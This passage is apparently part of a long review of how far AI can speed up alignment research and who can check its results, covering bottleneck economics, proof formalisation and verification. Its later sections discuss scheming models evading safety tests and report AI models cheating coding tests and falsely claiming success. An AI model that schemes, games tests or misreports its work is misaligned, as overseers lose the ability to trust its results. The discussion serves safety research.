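| Carrying out a specified task | Running a set of standard tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended work within one field | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Week-long projects in machine learning by mid-2027, if recent trends continue |
| Making a vague concern precise | Defining deception well enough to test for it | People perhaps twice as productive with AI, but no larger change within 18 months |
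| Judging what matters | Deciding which risks the field should study | Probably the last to be automated |

The test for lying in customer service involved all four. Running eighteen models through the cases was a specified task, and finding a training method that reduced lying was open-ended machine learning work. Somebody also had to make a vague concern precise by thinking of the neutral question that separates a lie from a mistake. Before any of this, somebody had to decide that lying under commercial pressure was worth studying.

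In the August study, the agents did the first two kinds of work, choosing their own methods as well as carrying them out. Agents therefore seem to be taking on open-ended work at least as fast as Africa expected, provided that a benchmark exists. People did the other two kinds when they chose the ten failures and decided how to measure them.

Africa thinks most alignment agendas are held up by a lack of precise questions, not a lack of people to run experiments. Africa therefore argues that funders should stop paying mainly for people who carry out specified tasks and spend more on senior researchers with good judgement. If this is right, agents will make such judgement more valuable, because each good question will lead to many more experiments.

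Of the five properties, the number of fields a task combines matters most for the burden of knowledge. If combining fields makes a task harder to automate, agents will be slowest to take over the work in which people most need breadth. However, one model can have read the literature of every field, so combining fields might be easier for AI than for people. Africa observes that the five properties tend to occur together. A project that joins law, psychology and machine learning is usually also vague and hard to check, and the vagueness and difficulty of checking may be the real obstacles. An experiment could separate these effects from breadth by giving agents problems that draw on one, two or four fields but are equally well specified and easy to score. If agents did as well on the four-field problems as on the others, breadth itself would not be holding them back.

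The forecasts for the last two categories rest on little evidence, as Africa acknowledges. Few good benchmarks test how well AI can make a concern precise, and the forecast for strategic judgement rests largely on the fact that nobody has claimed to automate it. One result suggests that AI's judgement is improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. But choosing the next step is easier than choosing the project, because somebody has already decided what the research is for.

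## How much faster research goes when AI relieves only some tasks

The agents in Anthropic's August study could try out a training method in half an hour, but people still had to choose the failures and decide how to measure them. If the agents worked ten times as fast, the whole project would speed up by less than that, because the other tasks would take as long as before. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) presents a model for calculating the overall speedup. This model concerns how quickly a team gets through all the work, whereas Jones's earlier one concerned what the team must know to carry out an idea.

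### Research as a set of tasks

Jones divides research into tasks, such as framing a question, writing code and running experiments. People can do all of them, and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do some. The speed of progress depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how good they are at those tasks for their cost, and how strongly the slow tasks hold back the rest. The number θ (theta) represents this last effect.

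If a project has *n* equally important tasks, and *r* is how much of each one the team gets done in a month, then the speed of the project is a type of average:

speed = [(r₁^θ + r₂^θ + … + rₙ^θ) / n]^(1/θ)

When θ is 1, this is the ordinary mean, and being very fast at one task makes up for being slow at another. The lower θ is, the more the slow tasks count. When θ is −1, it is the *harmonic mean*, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their speeds.

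The harmonic mean is easiest to understand by adding up the time each task takes. Suppose a project has two tasks that take a week each, one after the other. If AI does the first instantly, the project takes one week instead of two, so it goes twice as fast. The harmonic mean of the two speedups, infinity and 1, is also 2 / (0 + 1) = 2, while their ordinary mean is infinite.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

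The main evidence that θ is close to −1 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, which compared the impact of teams' papers and patents with the members' track records. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of fields and found that it was below zero in nearly all of them and about −1 in the median field. A θ of −1 corresponds to averaging the members' records with the harmonic mean. If one researcher's work usually gets 10 citations and another's gets 90, the harmonic mean is 18, much closer to the weaker record than the ordinary mean of 50.

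Jones also cites Amdahl's law, which likewise uses a harmonic mean to calculate how much faster a computer program runs when only some of its parts speed up. He argues from experience that enormous improvements in single tasks have rarely transformed a field. One calculation in a large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not accelerated to match.

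These historical examples are good evidence that bottlenecks exist, but we can't use them to tell whether θ is −1 or −0.5. Jones admits that nobody has a good measure of how fast economists' understanding grows. Economists may also have used computers to take on harder questions, which would hide some of the acceleration.

### The most that better machines can do

Suppose machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, and people keep the rest. Jones calculates that progress speeds up by a factor of:

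η = (1 − s)^(−1/b), where b = θ / (θ − 1)

Here *s* is the share of research spending that went to machines before they improved. In official statistics, about a third of research spending goes to things other than labour. If *s* is a third and θ is −1, then *b* is ½ and the exponent is −2, so research goes (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25 times as fast.

The exponent is −2 because perfect machines speed up the project in two ways. They free up a third of the budget, so the team can spend 1.5 times as much on the human tasks. The team also no longer waits for the machine tasks, which took up a third of the time, and this speeds up the project by another factor of 1.5. The total speedup is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

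Even this overstates AI's contribution, since much of the non-labour spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks, making it infinitely good at them speeds up research by a factor of 1.44.

Progress can go much faster if AI also takes over tasks from people:

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
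| 25% | 4 |
| 90% | 225 |

To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks, however good it was at them. If it took over 80%, machines would need to become only about ten times as productive. Jones therefore thinks the range of tasks AI can do matters more than doing a few of them extremely well.

But having machines do more of the tasks isn't enough on its own either. In one of his examples, machines start with half of the tasks and a third of the spending, then take over the remaining tasks without getting any better. Research goes only 2.25 times as fast, because running the machines still costs money.

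These figures describe the initial jump in speed, which would fade if good ideas are running out.

### An example with four tasks

Nobody has estimated these quantities for alignment research, so this example is only illustrative. Suppose a project consists of four equally important tasks: gathering knowledge from other fields, coding, running experiments that need a lot of computing power, and judging the results. Each starts with a speed of 1 and a quarter of the budget, and θ is −1.

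| What changes | Speed if each task keeps its budget | Speed if money can move between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering knowledge becomes free and instant | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| Coding does too | 2 | 4 |
| Judging also becomes half as productive | 1.33 | 2.75 |

The first row represents complete relief from the burden of knowledge. With fixed budgets, three of the four tasks take as long as before, so the project goes 4/3 times as fast. If the team can move the savings to the other three tasks, the project speeds up by another factor of 4/3.

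In the second row, half the work disappears, which doubles the speed. Moving the savings to the remaining work doubles it again. In the third row, judging becomes harder, perhaps because the results draw on fields that nobody on the team knows. With fixed budgets, this cancels the whole benefit of free coding. If the team can move money between tasks, it spends more on judging and keeps some of the benefit.

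Alignment projects probably fall somewhere between the two columns. A team that saves a programmer's salary can rent more computing power within a day, but if few people have experience judging deception experiments, it can't hire one as quickly. If all the savings from free knowledge and coding went to experiments and none to judging, the project would go 3 times as fast instead of 4. If judging also became half as productive, it would go 1.7 times as fast.

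The speedup depends heavily on the assumption of four equal tasks. If gathering knowledge took up half of a project instead of a quarter, making it free would speed up the project by a factor of 4 when money could move. If it took up a tenth, the factor would be 1.23. Researchers could estimate the actual share by dividing real projects into small tasks, as the AI benchmark PaperBench did when it split the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 parts.

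### Broad knowledge and slow experiments

In his April 2026 talk, Jones was optimistic about AI as a source of ideas, since it can combine more knowledge than any person holds. He was more cautious about how much it would speed up research. For example, Google DeepMind's GNoME system learned from the known stable materials and suggested about ten times as many new ones. But somebody still has to make a material and find out whether it is useful, so experiments limit how fast the research goes, however quickly AI produces suggestions.

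Jones expects AI to have its largest effects on work done entirely on a computer, such as programming and algorithm design. Most experiments on current AI models are of this kind, so alignment should gain more than cancer research, which needs laboratory work. But even research done entirely on computers can stall because of a mistake. Jones points out that 98% is a very good test score for an AI system, but a rocket with 2% of its parts faulty may not fly. A task counts as automated in his sense only if AI does it reliably enough that its errors don't make the project fail.

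Reports from AI developers and other technical workers fit the idea that speeding up one task has a limited effect on the whole. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates. One report found that the code merged per engineer rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of roughly 4 times.

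In the four-task example, making coding alone eight times as productive would make the project 1.4 times as fast if money could be moved between tasks. That matches the bottom of METR's range partly by luck, since more lines of code don't always mean more useful code, AI also helps with other tasks, and workers may misjudge their own productivity.

### Does θ describe AI research?

The estimate of θ comes from differences between people, but the model applies it to differences between tasks. Jones acknowledges this and thinks the same principle holds, though it may not. A senior scientist might save the best ideas for the strongest collaborators and give students safe, minor projects. Papers with a weaker co-author would then have less impact even if that person never held anyone back, and θ would look lower than it is.

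A more direct test would measure whether AI companies can make up for a shortage of one input with more of another. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily companies replace one input with another as prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is near 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions. A θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5.

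Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu's first calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58. That would mean extra researchers, human or artificial, could make up for scarce computing power, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. The second calculation allowed for the growing size of the leading models, since an experiment close to that size now needs far more computing. It gave an elasticity of about zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more experiments.

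The data can't show which calculation is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. Each calculation may also suit a different kind of alignment research. Agents that test training methods on small models can often replace one large experiment with several small ones, but a team that wants to know how the largest model behaves has to run that model.

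The results of the four-task example change considerably with θ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, which corresponds to a θ of about −0.64. With that value, if money can be reallocated, free knowledge and coding would make the project 5.9 times as fast instead of 4. If judging also became slower, the project would be 4.1 times as fast instead of 2.75, so slower judging would still reduce its speed by almost a third.

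### When the tasks themselves change

The calculations also assume that researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same way. If knowledge and code took almost no time to acquire and write, a team would probably reorganise its work around them. It could ask AI to look for flaws in a hundred experimental designs and run only the best one. If this halved the computing each result needed, the speed in the four-task example would rise from 4 to 5.5. Wider knowledge may therefore help a team choose better experiments as well as save reading time.

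But new tools can also create work for people. In a discussion of Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall points out that computers vastly improved important tasks in particle physics, yet people continued to do a large share of the important tasks. Jones expects something similar with AI, because researchers will add tasks to check its work when mistakes would be serious. AI that can check itself would leave less of this checking to people.

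### If AI takes over the remaining tasks

The most serious objection to these limits is that they hold only while there are tasks AI cannot do. AI systems are taking on more kinds of work every few months, so today's bottleneck may be automated next year. In Jones's formula with a θ of −1, halving the human share quadruples the maximum speed-up.

Tadepalli models this possibility for AI research in general. In the model, the share of tasks that only people can do never reaches zero, but research can still keep accelerating if that share shrinks fast enough. If the supply of computing power is fixed, developers must also keep getting more research out of each unit of it, because automating more tasks spreads it more thinly.

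Tadepalli estimates a return to research for each condition. If it is above 1, each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles what AI contributes, and progress can accelerate without more people or chips. The estimates are 3.45 for the growing range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, though both are very uncertain. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations that allowed for this uncertainty. The model leaves out the computing that experiments and training need, which could be a further bottleneck.

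The higher estimate rests on METR's measurements of how long a software or research task can be before AI fails at it half the time. These measurements are a reasonable guide to how quickly AI is taking over coding, but a less reliable guide to how well it can judge alignment results. A judge that is wrong half the time would be of little use, and a system that can complete a week of programming may be unable to assess whether an evaluation measures deception.

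Like Africa, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster. They describe the likely result as "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the parts of the work that AI hasn't improved hold it back. If alignment results are harder to check than those of other AI research, the same AI systems will speed up the development of more capable models more than they speed up work on making those models safe.

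If AI also took over judging in the four-task example, only the experiments would still cost money. If money could be moved between tasks, the project would then go 16 times as fast as at the start, compared with 4 times when only knowledge and coding were free. Automating judging would therefore bring a larger gain than either earlier step, provided the AI judged well enough that nobody had to repeat the work.

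## Who can check results that span several fields

If AI speeds up the rest of a project but checking the results gets slower, the project loses some of the time it saved, so it matters who can check them. Suppose an automated researcher ran the whole test for lying in customer service. Before a company relied on the result, somebody would have to check work that draws on five fields. If that takes an expert in each field, AI has only moved the burden of knowledge from doing the research to checking it.

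### What a checker has to do

A checker first has to understand the claim. In the lying test, that means knowing what counts as a lie and which conversations the result covers. A checker can learn this much in an afternoon, with an AI assistant's help if necessary.

The checker can then test the claim by rerunning the code or trying new cases. If the researcher has released the necessary files, this takes time and computing power more than broad knowledge. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research with some autonomy. Of these, 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a particular run.

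Omissions are harder to notice, because a report doesn't mention what its author never considered. If the researchers behind the lying test had only counted lies, they would have missed that one kind of training made the lies more successful. A checker who didn't know how such experiments usually go wrong would have had no reason to ask how successful the lies were.

Finally, somebody has to combine many results into a decision, such as whether a model is safe to release. A company might have hundreds of findings about lying, obedience and security, and would need to judge what they imply about untested situations.

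Even a single paper takes a lot of work to check. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, points out that a reviewer can often guess from the abstract whether a result is new or important. To find out whether it is true, the reviewer has to reconstruct a chain of evidence and assumptions that the paper only partly states, and every later reader has to repeat this work. The effort of writing a paper used to keep out some of the bad ones. AI has reduced that effort without making papers much easier to check.

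How long checking takes also depends on who does it. Celik and Al-Hashimi note that an expert may assess in minutes a claim that would take a novice days. They use the term *verification debt* for the checking a team still has to do when it builds on an unexamined claim. An unchecked idea does little harm while everyone treats it as a guess, but the debt begins when the next experiment depends on it.

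### A proof that no one person has mastered

In mathematics, a computer can now test a result that is too large for any one person to check. One such large result is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built. The theorem lists all of these pieces. Its proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians.

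Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind cites the proof of the classification of finite simple groups as an argument that no individual mathematician can fully absorb (*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Mathematicians accepted the proof partly by trusting one another, and *Big mathematics*, by Remmert and Waldecker, treats trust and consensus as part of its history. Even a condensed overview by four specialists runs to 350 pages, according to Scientific American.

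In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a computer-checked version of the proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to rewrite the proof as 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel, a small program that applies the rules of logic, checked the whole proof. Nobody had to read the 43 million lines, and a person can run the kernel without knowing any group theory.

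The work also uncovered mistakes that people had missed. Most were misprints or forgotten conditions, but in 34 places Axiom had to depart noticeably from the published argument. The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, a key claim in Walter's 1986 proof of the theorem was false. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the four specialists behind the short version, to close the gap with a new theorem that builds on a 1976 theory of Solomon's. The experts had been right about the classification, despite relying on a flawed proof.

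People also have to make sure that the computer has checked the right theorem. If the code defined "simple group" slightly too narrowly, Lean would accept a flawless proof of a different statement. A second project, by researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick, had this problem when formalising four theorems from the classification. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the source texts used conflicting definitions and left out conditions that specialists would take for granted. The system stopped at unclear passages and referred them to a person. This check is still much less work than checking the proof, since a specialist can read a theorem and its definitions without reading its proof.

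### What a correct answer leaves out

Even after a proof has been checked, people may not understand why the theorem is true. Twenty-five Fields Medalists made this point in September 2026 in a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which one of them published on his blog (Tao, 2026). They consider solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Traditionally, mathematicians spend years discussing and simplifying a solution until it fits in a textbook, and they find new questions along the way. A stream of verdicts on whether statements are true could cut this process short.

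Nguyen replies that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't digested, and that expertise has always been selective. This is a good reply when people only need to use a result. A theorem holds in every case its statement covers, so someone can apply it safely without knowing the proof.

Alignment researchers can't rely on their results in this way. If a training method reduces lying in 112 customer-service cases, no logical rule extends the result to the 113th case, or to a model that negotiates contracts. To predict whether the method will work in those cases, somebody needs an idea of why it worked. The medallists' distinction therefore matters even more in alignment than in mathematics, because people need understanding to go beyond the cases they have tested.

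Alignment also lacks an exact statement to check, since nobody knows how to write "this model will not deceive its users" in Lean. Researchers can prove narrower things, such as that a program never sends a file without permission, but the proof would not show whether the file was truthful. Combining results is also safer in mathematics. If a computer has verified 380 separate steps and the way they fit together, the conclusion is as certain as the steps. A conclusion that combines experimental findings is harder to trust, because each finding carries some uncertainty and the uncertainties can be related in ways that are hard to see.

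### How honest research could give false confidence

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argue that this last problem could lead developers to release a dangerous system even if no AI tried to sabotage the research. Their argument, from May 2026, runs as follows:

1. Developers use each generation of AI agents to study whether the next is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system is not *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal.
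2. Nobody can measure this directly, because it would mean putting the system where it could do serious harm and waiting to see. Researchers study substitutes instead, such as honesty tests, or smaller models that they have deliberately made deceptive.
3. Somebody has to judge how much the substitutes reveal about the real system. This is a hard-to-supervise task, with no clear test of success and on which human judgement is itself unreliable. Agents that learn from human judgements will learn the mistakes in them.
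4. Somebody also has to combine the findings. They share assumptions, methods and often the same underlying model, so several can be wrong for the same reason. Treating them as independent produces too much confidence.
5. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Here the error might come to light only after the developer had released the system.

An invented example shows how much the fourth step can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. Researchers run ten tests, each of which would catch a scheming model half the time and would never flag a model that isn't scheming. The model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming model had a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all, and the probability that this model is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100.

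Now suppose that all ten tests rest on one assumption about how models represent their goals. The assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, none of the tests would catch a schemer. This raises the probability that the model is a schemer a hundredfold, to about 1 in 41. An eleventh test of the same kind would hardly change that probability, but an equally good test that didn't depend on the assumption would halve it.

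Human researchers share assumptions too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. But Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to catch than errors in human research. Training rewards work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those people overlook. Some will be mistakes a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model being tested can see it. Copies of one model share blind spots, and they can produce more work than reviewers have time to read. More advanced systems might also rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

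This argument is about what could happen, and evidence for it from existing systems is limited. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. These faults are serious, but Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can currently catch many such errors fairly easily. The fifth step is also less certain for small advances than for large ones, because a slightly more capable model with a hidden fault might cause a minor incident that developers could learn from. The argument is most convincing for a system that could do irreversible harm the first time it fails.

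Greater breadth would solve only some of these problems. It would help a programmer catch a badly worded questionnaire, which a psychologist could easily spot. But nobody is yet an expert on how an AI more capable than people will behave, so even someone at the frontier of every relevant field would have to guess. Breadth matters more for combining results, because two papers may make the same assumption in the vocabulary of different fields, and a reader who knows only one of those fields would probably count the papers as independent.

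### The client who cannot tell

Wentworth thinks the main obstacle to handing alignment research to AI will be the ignorance of the people handing it over. He compares them to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The expert can't convince the client that the request is impossible, and a less honest expert would draw something impressive and take the money.

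Even finding a good expert takes some expertise. Wentworth cites the essayist Paul Graham's observation that someone without taste in design can't pick a good designer, because they can't tell from a portfolio who is good. In the same way, a person who doesn't understand alignment can't tell which of an AI's answers to reward. Trial and error won't help, since the client never discovers that anything went wrong. Wentworth believes a better interface could prevent some misunderstandings, but its designer would need to know which ones to expect. His main advice is for people to learn more about the hard parts of alignment themselves, and he adds that even knowledge well short of expertise helps.

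Critics answer that people often delegate work they couldn't do themselves, and that checking is often easier than doing. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but only a moment to confirm that 83 times 97 is right. If this were true of alignment research, a client with modest knowledge of the field could commission excellent work. It is true of the parts with a reliable test, which is why Anthropic's agents could make progress on benchmarks. It is much less clear that checking a benchmark's design is easier than designing it, because an evaluation that misses a kind of deception produces the same reassuring score as one that correctly finds none.

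Another reply is that the argument applies equally to human work. If people can't recognise a good solution to alignment, they can't recognise one from a human colleague either, so the field would be in trouble even without AI. Wentworth could respond that people learn to judge research by doing it, and those who outsource it may not. The experiment at the trading company IG gives a little evidence for his milder claim that partial knowledge helps, since staff from a closer field benefited more from AI.

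### Judging the work or the worker

People also decide whether to trust specialist work they cannot follow by looking at how it was produced. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes judging an output from judging the process behind it. A physicist might check the accuracy of a string theory textbook by working through its claims, while anyone else would consider the reputations of the professors who wrote it and whether other experts had reviewed it.

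Most real judgements depend on both the result itself and what we know about its source. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent such a story. If Bob were vastly more intelligent, the same alibi would be weaker evidence. This partly answers the claim that outsourcing to AI is no worse than relying on colleagues. We usually have good reason to think a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, and less reason to think this of an AI system trained to win approval.

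Trusting the process that produces results could considerably reduce the need for breadth, because specialists could assess an AI system once instead of checking every project. Suppose statisticians examined 200 randomly chosen analyses by an AI assistant and found no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors would then very probably be below 1.5%, and an alignment team with no statistician could use that estimate. But a safety assessment that depended on 100 such analyses, each with a 1.5% chance of a serious error, would have a 78% chance of containing at least one. The estimate also applies only to similar analyses, and only if the system works as carefully when nobody is examining it, which a scheming system might not do.

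Carlsmith suggests evaluating work that nobody can judge directly by studying how AI systems generalise from easier problems. For example, researchers could train a system on physics problems at the first level of difficulty and test it on the second. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on the third, which they can't mark. Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful, pointing out that predicting the results of existing honesty tests is good training for designing new ones only if the existing tests measure honesty.

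Carlsmith is fairly optimistic because much of alignment research resembles sciences that people already judge well. He compares three ways of judging research:

| How people judge the work | Example from alignment |
|---|---|
| They see whether a score improves | Reducing how often a model flatters users |
| They compare a hypothesis with data and test its predictions | Finding out whether training on faulty code makes a model misbehave elsewhere |
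| They think and argue about it, with no decisive test | Deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a model is safe |

Physics and biology have made steady progress with data and predictions, while philosophers still disagree about very old questions. Companies have strong commercial reasons to learn how to judge AI's work in medicine and engineering, and alignment researchers could use the same methods. However, a failed drug experiment wastes money and time, whereas researchers may not get a second attempt after a mistaken safety assessment. The methods might also arrive too late if companies automate AI research before biology.

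Carlsmith, like Bowkis and colleagues, regards the final verdict on safety as a judgement that experiments inform but don't settle. Carlsmith thinks people could probably make that judgement for a system about as good as a top human researcher, and could then use such systems to improve their methods of evaluation. But Bowkis and colleagues worry that an error in the first verdict would carry over into all the later ones.

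### Dividing the work of checking

Large proofs are easier to check once they are divided into parts. Axiom's agents worked from a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to 虎嗅网. Ma proposes a similar "blueprint" to accompany ordinary research papers. It would list a paper's claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, and link them to show which supports which. A reviewer could then examine one link without reconstructing the whole argument.

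Writing a blueprint is extra work for the author, but many readers can benefit. If it takes ten hours to write and saves each reader two, it loses four hours overall with three readers and saves 30 with 20. Ma's working prototype shows that such a document is possible, but not that it helps reviewers find more errors. One could test this by planting mistakes in a set of papers and giving the blueprints to a random half of the reviewers.

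Splitting up a question helps less when the parts themselves require judgement. One part of a safety assessment might be whether an experiment on a deliberately deceptive small model is evidence about a large one, and experts could disagree about that as much as about the whole assessment. Bowkis and colleagues add that most existing methods for splitting up a question assume the answers fit together by simple logic. These methods don't account for the possibility that the answers are all wrong for the same reason.

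Once a project is divided into parts, the team can send each part to someone who knows the subject. Celik and Al-Hashimi recommend recording which claims depend on which, assigning any claim outside the researcher's expertise to a suitable reviewer, and delaying decisions that depend on it until the review is done. In the lying test, a lawyer could check the refund rules and a statistician the intervals. The project still needs a team with broad expertise, but it might need each specialist for only an hour.

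Specialists can still miss problems that fall between their fields. With the bootstrap, for example, a statistician may know that the conversations have to be independent, and a machine-learning researcher may know that the model repeats itself, but someone has to put the two facts together to notice the error. So at least one person on the project needs working knowledge of several fields, though they don't need to be at the frontier of each.

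There may also be too few specialists to check the results. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which computing power keeps making tasks cheaper to do, while the cost of checking them stays tied to human time. In the model, people can afford to check a shrinking share of what AI produces, and companies are tempted to use the rest unchecked. The paper also predicts that fewer people will gain the experience that checking requires as AI takes over junior work. These predictions are theoretical, but mathematicians have already encountered something like the first. Celik and Al-Hashimi report that OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated manuscripts at once, at different stages of verification, and later revised or withdrew some of them.

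### Using other models as reviewers

AI reviewers could greatly reduce this backlog. They are trained on the literature of every field, so in principle a panel of models could supply the breadth that no human reviewer has. AI reviews are already common. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference.

This works better when the models make different mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of errors get past both. But if both always miss the same 10% of errors, and their other misses are unrelated, about 11% get past both, and adding reviewers with the same blind spot can't bring that below 10%. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI may create false confidence for this reason. Models from different companies probably share fewer blind spots than copies of one model, though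 they learn from much of the same text. Researchers could measure the overlap by planting known errors and counting those that all the models miss.

An outside check is more useful than another opinion. Ding and colleagues observe that the clearest successes of AI in research paired a system that proposes ideas with a program that tests them. Of the nine systems in their survey that ran a full cycle of proposing, testing and revising, only one had its results validated from outside during the cycle, and it predates today's language models. Alignment researchers can sometimes arrange such a check. In the lying test, for example, a program verified the grader's quotations, though it couldn't catch an accurate quotation that the grader had misjudged.

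Clearer reports would help both people and AI reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture its findings. Researchers would score these studies by how well another agent could predict the original findings from them alone. People would have less to read and fewer hidden connections to trace. But if the original studies shared an error, a good condensation would reproduce it. A readable report can also make weak work more persuasive, especially if the agent learned to write by pleasing its readers.

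### Testing whether outsiders can judge

Carlsmith proposes experiments that would show how much breadth a checker needs, and so do Bowkis and colleagues. The experiments would use questions that specialists can answer and outsiders can't. In Carlsmith's example, researchers would keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training, then ask physicists from other specialties to reproduce those results with the system's help. If the physicists succeed, AI can make up for knowledge that its supervisor lacks. Bowkis and colleagues would also have one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team try to find them with AI assistance.

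For alignment, the outsiders could be machine-learning researchers who judge studies that depend on psychology or law. Some would work alone, some with one AI reviewer, some with several different AI reviewers, and some with an hour of a specialist's time. Comparing how many planted errors each group found would show whether AI can replace the specialist, and how many more errors would be missed if it did. The experiment couldn't measure how well anyone judges questions that specialists also get wrong, because nobody would have the right answers to compare with.
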